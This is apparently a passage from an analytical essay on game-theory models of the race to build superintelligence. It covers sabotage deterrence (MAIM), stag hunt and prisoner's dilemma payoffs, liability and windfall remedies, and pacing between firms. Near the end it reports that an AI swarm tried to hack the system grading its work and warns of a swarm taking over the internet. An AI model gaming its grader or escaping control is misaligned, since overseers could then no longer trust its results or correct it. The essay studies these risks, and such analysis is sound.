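If a country loses the race but its citizens survive, they or their descendants may one day be free. Arthur Compton's preference for Nazi rule over the risk of ending humanity relied on this possibility. Aschenbrenner would reply that ASI removes the ways people used to recover. An obedient robot army could certainly put down a revolt, but it would not stop a ruler or a successor from deciding to loosen control, which might happen over centuries. Even a modest chance of recovery, which extinction rules out, makes domination less bad.

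Rendall and colleagues warn that winning the race could also lead to tyranny at home. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the threats he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, and lists AI companies lower down. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and he wants their domestic use banned.

The risk of tyranny at home should count against racing. Suppose one American victory in ten leads to a lasting dictatorship at home, and that this is as bad as extinction. The total chance of tyranny from racing then rises from 10 to 18 percent. The chance of tyranny from coordinating above which racing is better rises from 13.3 to 21.4 percent.

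### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials who dread losing to a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, just as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". It proposes an option between racing and agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power threatens to disable any project that could soon let a rival dominate. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds.

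The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. One proposed trigger is AI that does AI research without human involvement. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They hope the standoff would keep states from rushing to build ASI for some years, while states set up inspections. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the idea partly as a forecast that great powers will attack ASI projects out of fear for their own survival.

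The main objection to sabotage is that it could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to protect their projects better over time. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A government might also strike in the false belief that a rival was hiding a more advanced system. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gave in would lose its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose through sabotage anyway.

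Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to ASI would tempt states to attack one another, and that clear warnings make a miscalculation less likely. Even a state that ignored the warnings would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it still pressed ahead, they say, its rivals could consider "sober next steps". Critics expect a war at that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear escalation. They also expect deterrence to work only for a while, since developers may eventually not need huge data centres.

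Sabotage could also help enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. In the worked example, coordinating does badly when a cheater wins every race that follows a breakdown. If the threat of sabotage reduced the cheater's wins to half of those races, coordinating would be better than racing at all three ratings, provided that carrying out the threat did not start a war.

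## What each rival should do in a single decision

A government decides only whether its own side builds ASI. The chance of extinction also depends on what its rival does, so the government can't choose directly between p_R and p_C. Racing can therefore be the better choice for each party even when it is worse for everyone collectively, which is the gap between steps 5 and 6 of the argument.

### One table, two games

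*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vaughn Papenhausen, 2026) uses a simple model to work out when that gap closes. Two rivals each decide once whether to race or to pause, and pausing means not building ASI at all. If neither builds it, both score 0. If only one does, there is a probability p that its ASI escapes control and both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other gets L, which is negative because the winner takes something from the loser. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first ASI matters, because it can defeat any later one or prevent it from being built.

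The last two columns of this table use W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9.

| What a party and its rival do | Payoff to the party | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival pauses | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| It pauses, the rival races | (1 − p)L − pD | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |

A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. The party finds it by comparing the first two rows if the rival pauses, and the last two if the rival races. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other.

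At p = 5 percent, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 0.5 rather than 0 if the rival pauses, and −0.45 rather than −1.4 if the rival races. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer the 0 they get if both pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At this p, step 5 of the argument is true and step 6 is false.

At p = 20 percent, a party that races alone expects to lose 1, so the best response to a pause is to pause. The best response to racing is still to race, which yields −1.8, while pausing yields −2.6. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, mutual pausing and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first.

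The game changes where racing alone is worth exactly 0. That happens when (1 − p)W = pD, or

p = W / (W + D).

This is the same threshold that determined whether a single decision-maker should race in "Treating extinction as a very large finite loss", but here it determines only what a party should do if its rival pauses. When D is nine times W, as in the table, the threshold is 10 percent, which lies between the two columns.

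Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that ASI can't be controlled the way nuclear weapons have been. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, which deters an attack. But building an uncontrollable ASI is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. The formula gives that threshold for a stable pause only if extinction is no worse than winning is good. Because Amodei and Musk put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, Papenhausen thinks they should regard an agreement with China as possible.

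But the ratio of D to W could be lower than Papenhausen assumes. One reader replied that, for the person deciding, ASI could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen doubted that government officials take this into account but thought the heads of AI companies might. A company and its government could then agree on p but face different games because their ratios of D to W differ.

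A third game is possible if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. For example, if L is −0.5 instead of −1 and p is below about 2.7 percent, both sides expect to gain when both race, and they prefer that to both pausing. Game theorists call this deadlock, and even step 5 is false in this case.

### Why a larger loss doesn't stop the race

As D grows without limit, the threshold W / (W + D) falls towards zero, so any chance of extinction above zero makes mutual pausing an equilibrium if D is large enough. Papenhausen's model supports the strong version of the argument only this far, and only if the pause itself carries no risk. If mutual pausing carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, no value of D could push the threshold below 2 percent.

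A rival that races is a different matter. Subtracting the payoff of pausing from the payoff of racing gives

[(1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD] − [(1 − p)L − pD] = (1 − p)(W − L)/2.

D has cancelled. If the rival is going to build ASI anyway, humanity already faces the risk p, and in this model a second racer doesn't add to it. Joining the race affects only who wins if all goes well. At p = 20 percent racing is better by 0.8, whether extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good or nine trillion times. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium for every p below 100 percent. (Tan finds the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy, which "What rivals do as the race unfolds" describes.)

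Under a rule that gives avoiding extinction lexical priority, a party should still race against a rival that races. The chance of extinction is the same whether or not the party joins the race, so the choice depends on the finite gain from racing.

A larger D does reduce the trust that pausing requires. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. When losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing has the higher expected value if

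q > (1 − p)W / (pD).

With p at 20 percent and D at 9, a party should pause if it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will. With D at 99, it needs only 4 percent. Katzke and Futerman claim more generally that a party needs less confidence when the difference between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection is wider.

That is true when the difference widens because extinction is worse, but not when it widens because losing is worse. If L is −9 instead of −1, the payoff from mutual racing falls from −1.8 to −5, yet the confidence required rises from 44 to 80 percent. Fear of losing can therefore make coordination much harder to achieve, but Papenhausen is right that it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because L doesn't appear in the threshold W / (W + D).

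The two games call for different treaties. Inspection changes what each side believes about the other but, as Katzke and Futerman point out, not anyone's payoffs. In a stag hunt that is enough, because a party that knows its rival has paused wants to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party that knows this can gain by racing alone, so the treaty also needs penalties. In the 5 percent column, the penalty for racing against a rival that pauses would have to exceed 0.5.

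We can't tell which game the rivals are in by watching them race, since mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly distinguishes the fact that people are racing from whether their incentives reward it. Grace imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each hoping for treasure and none sure whose soldiers are inside. The other cities' hurry is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. She thinks people who mistake the existence of a race for an incentive to join it too readily accept the downsides of speed and give up on persuading their rivals. However, the comparison leaves out the shared danger, because a city that refuses its horse is safe from the soldiers inside, while a country that refuses to build ASI can still be destroyed by one built elsewhere.

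### The same pattern in RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts from different assumptions. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

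Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore changes a country's payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Against a rival that accelerates, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, because it bears c either way. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, so the extra chance of being first is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is small, say 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 5, accelerating alone yields 3 and mutual restraint yields 6, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c is.

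In this model, both countries bear c in full even if the careful one finishes first, so a careful country can't make the world safer by winning.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. Let u be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country has to stick with one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

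((1 − u)/u) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

is less than the extra return per round from going slowly instead of accelerating alone. With c at 1 and u at 90 percent, the extra return has to be above 0.11. With u at 50 percent, it has to be above 1. So when AGI is close, careful development needs a larger commercial advantage, and it may well have none if faster developers bring better products to market.

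Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are equal at every pace, then by the report's formula restraint holds when c is above (1 − u)(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, this threshold is 0.2, compared with 2 in the single decision, because a country that accelerates first has a head start for only one round, and AGI has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in that round.

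This works only if countries detect cheating within a round. Abraham and colleagues also keep u the same at either pace. If accelerating brought AGI closer, the cheating country's head start would be more likely to decide the race.

By contrast, another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the United States and China and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. In Root's single-decision game, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest growth. Cooperation may become possible once Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

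### When pausing is best even against a racer

Roussel and colleagues reach a more favourable result for pausing. In their model, a party that considers catastrophe bad enough should pause even if its rival races. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything;
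- C, the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the faster or more capable side less certain to win.

A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none.

A pause in this model slows a party down but doesn't take it out of the contest. Take two equally capable rivals, with the winner taking everything and uncertainty set at 0.1. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these chances for a party whose rival is racing:

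| | If the party races | If it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It wins and keeps control | 42.5% | 18.2% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 12.26% |

Pausing lowers the party's chance of winning safely by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.74 points. It is worthwhile if catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival also pauses, that threshold falls to about 1.6.

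These thresholds divide the possibilities into four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. Equal rivals are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, and racing is then the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, a stag hunt in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each side pauses whatever the other does.

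The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of finishing first from 12 to 38 percent by racing. When C is 2, the laggard races and the frontrunner still prefers to pause. Once C is above about 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause, and mutual pausing becomes the only equilibrium. Equal rivals need a much higher C, 8.9, for mutual pausing to be the only equilibrium.

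Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas somebody always wins, so uncertainty acts more like luck, which reduces the value of going faster. They instead attribute the effect to doubt about whether ASI is possible at all.

This result probably doesn't apply to a real moratorium, because a country that has stopped developing ASI can't win the race to build it. The pausing party in the model is closer to a developer that continues with great care. If the pausing party had no chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent whether it raced or paused, and C would cancel just as D does in Papenhausen's model. The assumption that careful development carries no risk is also optimistic. If it carried a 5 percent risk, the threshold against a racer would rise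 from 8.9 to 13.8.

Still, D or C can't determine a party's choice unless that choice changes the total chance of extinction. In Papenhausen's model and RAND's, one party's restraint doesn't change that chance once the other has decided to race, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint always lowers it a little. In that last model, if C is unlimited, even a tiny risk from racing makes pausing each party's best choice, so step 6 follows from the strong version after all.

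*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the same model to general readers. It emphasises that loss of control is a public cost, which falls on the developer as well as its rival. This gives a country a selfish reason not to create the danger, but a much weaker reason to hold back when somebody else is creating it anyway. The essay doesn't claim that C is already high enough, and takes current investment as a sign that the major powers still expect to gain from racing. It does argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements and polls, such as a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Such answers probably reflect how likely people think extinction is at least as much as how bad they think it would be, and C measures only the second.

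### Assumptions that decide the game

Papenhausen's cancellation depends on the first ASI settling everything. In the discussion below the post, Papenhausen acknowledged that pausing can be best whatever the rival does if a loser's misaligned ASI can also cause extinction. Let r be the chance that the second ASI kills everyone after the first has turned out safe. When losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing against a racer is better if

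r > W / D.

r has to be above 11 percent if D is nine times W, and above 0.1 percent if D is 1,000 times W. As D grows without limit, any positive r is enough. The size of r depends on how completely the first ASI dominates. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage can assume that the winner would stop other projects, so r is close to zero. A rival who doubts that the winner would dominate has less to gain from racing and more reason to think that a second project adds to the danger.

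When rivals are unequal, the leader is harder to persuade to pause in Papenhausen's model, because pausing means giving up a likely victory. If one side would win 90 percent of the time when both race, with p at 5 percent and the other figures as in the table, mutual racing is worth 0.31 to the leader and −1.21 to its rival. The leader prefers the race to a mutual pause, so its rival would have to offer it something in return for stopping. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is harder to persuade, because a leader that pauses will probably still win.

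The models also assume that both sides agree about the risk. Suppose one government puts p at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, with D at 9 for both. The second will race whatever the first does. The first knows this and races too, because it expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from pausing alone. One confident government is therefore enough to make mutual racing the only equilibrium. Evidence that raised the confident government's estimate might change this, but inspectors would only confirm that it is racing. Both sides can also end up racing when each puts p at 20 percent but thinks the other puts it at 5.

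The more rivals there are, the less confident a party can be that all of them will pause. If there is one rival, with an 80 percent chance of pausing, a party in the 20 percent column should pause too. If there are five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them pause is only 33 percent, and racing is better.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety rather than simply racing or pausing. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share of those resources to speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would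 hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of policies that limit resources such as computing power also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors' best response is to slow down too.

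## What rivals do as the race unfolds

Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to a rival's releases as the race unfolds. Two models of such a race lead to opposite conclusions about whether a worse shared catastrophe makes rivals more careful. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a party deploys its system. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, enough danger can lead two profit-seeking firms to hold back without a treaty.

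### Leading and following

Tan models two states working on a system far more capable than people. He calls it AGI, but his description fits ASI. The race ends when one state, the leader, deploys its system, and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system and s the share of it that goes to the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both sides lose D. The expected payoffs are

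leader: (1 − s) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: s × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The expected loss, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, because holding back doesn't protect the follower from the leader's mistake. A state is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. Setting them equal removes the loss and leaves

(1 − 2s) × π × V = I.

A state therefore deploys to forestall its rival once V is above the preemption threshold,

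V_P = I / [(1 − 2s) × π].

D has dropped out, as it did in Papenhausen's model. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Deploying is worth its risk only if the leader's payoff is above zero. That requires V to be above the survival threshold,

V_S = [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − s) × π].

Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The width of the region is V_S − V_P. Each extra unit of D adds (1 − π) / [(1 − s) × π] to it, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (Tan's paper prints the difference as V_P − V_S, which would shrink as D grew, but its conclusion is right.)

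Suppose the winner takes everything, so s is 0. Let I be 1 and let π be 90 percent.

| | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Survival threshold | 112.2 | 1,112.2 |
| Width of the suicide region | 111.1 | 1,111.1 |
| Leader's payoff if V is 10 | −92 | −992 |
| Follower's payoff if V is 10 | −100 | −1,000 |

In both columns, a state's payoff is 8 higher if it leads than if it follows, so each state wants to deploy first. But both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each a payoff of 0.

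In the model, π rises as safety research continues. Tan doesn't calculate when the states would deploy, but his formulas imply a date if V stays at 10. Suppose the first possible system is certain to be unsafe, and research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk each year. With D at 1,000, a state without a rival would wait at least 21 years, until the system was 99.1 percent likely to be safe. With a rival, each state would try to deploy just before the other, which would make the date earlier until it reached the first moment when leading is better than following. That moment comes in less than six months, when the chance of catastrophe is still 90 percent.

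Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0. Striking is then worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds [I + (1 − π) × D] / π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds. This is the survival threshold with s at 0, and it rises with D. Deterrence works because restraint keeps a state safe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument for general readers, points out that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. In the example, however, each state would still deploy if π were 50 percent and D were 1,000, because leading would be worth −496 and following −500.

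Tan expects a limited disaster to do little to slow the race, although some people hope it would serve as a warning. He thinks it would mainly raise people's estimate of D. If each side thinks its own system is the safer one, a higher D even speeds up the race, through the saviour premium. A disaster could also make people less confident that the system is safe, but cutting π from 90 to 50 percent raises the preemption threshold only from 1.1 to 2. On his account, a disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

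As evidence, he notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as researchers were warning about extinction. This is consistent with his model, but also with the possibility that both governments thought the risk was small.

### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make the leader alone liable for an extra sum if its system is unsafe. This liability doesn't cancel, because the follower wouldn't owe it. A liability of 2D would make the leader wait for the same value of V as a planner who counted the loss to both sides, which in the example is (1 + 200) / 0.9 = 223.3.

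Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so Tan wants the leader to hand over the money before deploying, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. He argues that this would deter fatal mistakes as well as survivable ones, since the same misalignment could cause either and the leader can't tell in advance which.

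He admits that no company or state could post a deposit twice as large as the loss from global ruin, but his escrow design needs much less. If the leader loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, the deposit only has to exceed the advantage of leading over following, which is 8 in the example whether D is 1,000 or 10,000. That is still nearly as large as the prize, which is enormous for a state that hopes to dominate the world. Someone also has to hold the money where the winner can't take it back. The scheme is therefore much more practical for companies under a functioning government than for rival great powers.

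The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute the profits from advanced AI. The follower's share has to reach

s* = (1 − π) × D / [I + 2 × (1 − π) × D].

With D at 1,000, this is 100 / 201, or 49.8 percent. The preemption and survival thresholds then both equal the planner's value of 223.3, and the suicide region disappears. If V is only 10, a share above 44 percent makes following better than leading.

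If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the winner would dominate, the follower would keep some of the prize even without a treaty. But a small share changes little. Keeping 20 percent raises the preemption threshold only from 1.1 to 1.9. To forgo preemption, the follower must expect nearly half the prize and trust the winner to hand it over even once the winner can refuse.

### Two firms that can change speed

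In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the total development it has done, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between zero and one. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster hazard, the rate at which this happens, never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

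Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capabilities race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

Which strategies are stable depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as the real race. A firm's own full-speed development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. The stable strategies change at two cutoffs for the effective hazard, (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α.

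For example, let α be 30 percent a year, β 20 percent and g one half, so that the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent. If firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and the hazard is constant above the threshold, the strategies have these values, measured in years of current profit:

| Effective hazard | Stable strategies | Example | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
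| Low (below 5% a year) | Racing only | 2% | 14.3 | 10 |
| Intermediate (5 to 15%) | Racing and pacing | 10% | 6.7 | 10 |
| High (above 15%) | Pacing only | 20% | 4.0 | 10 |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if both race, because the extra growth in profits outweighs the danger to those profits, and neither firm counts the danger to everyone else. At intermediate hazard they face a stag hunt, in which each firm gains by slowing down only if the other does too. When the hazard is high, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never will, because the leader's capability alone determines the danger until the rival catches up.

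A leader that tries to pace may lose little even at intermediate hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down, finds that its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival has caught up. Its payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start.

However, the pacing strategy doesn't always lead to safety. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms following this strategy lose so much by waiting that they race anyway. In the 10 percent example, two firms with equal capabilities pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. Firms can also cooperate without being safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms may both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, and their conditions for this hold in the same example.

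### Safety progress, patience and hidden models

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. A hazard of 10 percent then rules out permanent racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the frontier's lead over safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

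When the danger grows during the race, patience makes pacing easier to sustain, because impatient firms mostly ignore the later, most dangerous years. Suppose each year of racing adds one percentage point to the hazard. For firms that discount the future at 15 percent a year, the effective hazard is then 6.4 percent, which is enough to sustain pacing. For firms that discount it at 30 percent, the effective hazard is 3.7 percent and only racing is stable.

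Secrecy makes pacing harder. An AI company's strongest model may be one that it has not released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which rivals see a model only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed lag. Each firm uses a grim trigger, as in RAND's model, so a cheater can build a lead for the whole length of the lag before its rival starts racing. With the figures above, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

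| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% a year | 1 year |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Amodei, whose plan begins with such evaluators, compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But evaluators shorten the lag only if their findings reach rivals, so private reports to a company's own board would not help.

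The model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its owner deploys it. But the OpenAI swarm that alarmed Amodei tried to hack the system grading its work, so an undeployed AI can be dangerous too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going on. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible.

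Faster detection can do harm at moderate levels of trust. It reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, firms again have an incentive to stop.

### Where the models disagree

Tan compares leading with following at a single moment. He assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will deploy immediately with the same chance of catastrophe, so restraint affects only who gets the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that slows down lowers the danger for a while, and its rival may respond by slowing down too. A firm can therefore compare racing with a future in which neither firm races.

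This difference determines whether the size of the catastrophe matters. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the losses to society. In the low-hazard example, racing is worth 14.3 years of profit and pacing is worth 10. If a disaster cost each firm a further 15 years of profit, at the level it had reached by then, racing would also be worth 10. With a larger loss, pacing would be better. As the loss grows without limit, the lower cutoff falls to zero, so any hazard makes pacing better than racing. This is the strong version's conclusion, but it depends on the assumption that pacing carries no risk.

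The models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. When Fudenberg and Koh's firms have equal capabilities and one always races, the other can't lower the danger by slowing down, because its rival advances the frontier at the same speed either way. The loss therefore cancels out, as it does in Tan's model.

D can also matter in Tan's model, before the race begins. The states rush because each expects the other to deploy, but something must first cause that expectation. In the earlier example, a lone state would want to deploy once its system was 99.1 percent likely to be safe, so its rival has reason to move first. If research could never raise that chance above 99 percent, deploying would be worth at most 9.9 − 10 − 1 = −1.1, so neither state would ever want to go first and mutual waiting would be stable. If D were 10,000, a lone state would require a 99.9 percent chance of safety,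 so research would be less likely ever to set off the rush. Tan accepts that restraint may be possible before a race. He says that RAND's model, in which mutual restraint can be stable, describes that period, whereas his own describes a race already under way.

### Which assumptions fit AI development now

Competition between AI companies looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. The companies already earn money from their current systems, release new ones repeatedly and can see what their rivals release. Some of their leaders say they would slow down if the others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

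The change in opinion in September also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a greater hazard moves firms towards pacing, whereas in Tan's it has little effect. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet, and the heads of rival companies soon backed his call for a slowdown. But their support did not bind them to slow down, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

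Developers also have some control over the danger, contrary to Tan's assumption that the risk is the same whoever deploys. The risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. However, one company's care makes only its own systems safer.

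In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company's restraint might achieve. In his model, three laboratories each add to a shared risk of catastrophe, including loss of control. He takes much of his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his illustrative figures for full speed, the laboratories devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

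| Who slows almost to a stop | Rivals' computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory | 35% | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | No unrestrained rivals | 6% |

This result falls between those of the other two models. One laboratory's restraint lowers the danger, and its rivals slow down somewhat, but that restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one level of effort for the whole period, so the threat of a later race can't restrain them as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

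Gan is also less optimistic about safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept their current pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would respond by racing faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It also doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so rivals may still learn about a hidden model only when its owner releases it. The speed limit that Amodei wants in law, and the embedded evaluators that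 Mowshowitz also proposes, would fill these gaps if every company had to comply.

Tan's assumptions would fit better if AI's help in building its successors, which has already begun, suddenly turned a lead of a few months into a decisive one. A rival would then have no time to respond by slowing down or speeding up. The assumptions also fit the United States and China better than they fit companies in the same country. The US government can require American companies to admit evaluators and can punish those that cheat, but no authority can do this to both countries. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its AI projects, so each might not learn that the other had raced ahead until the new system was in use.
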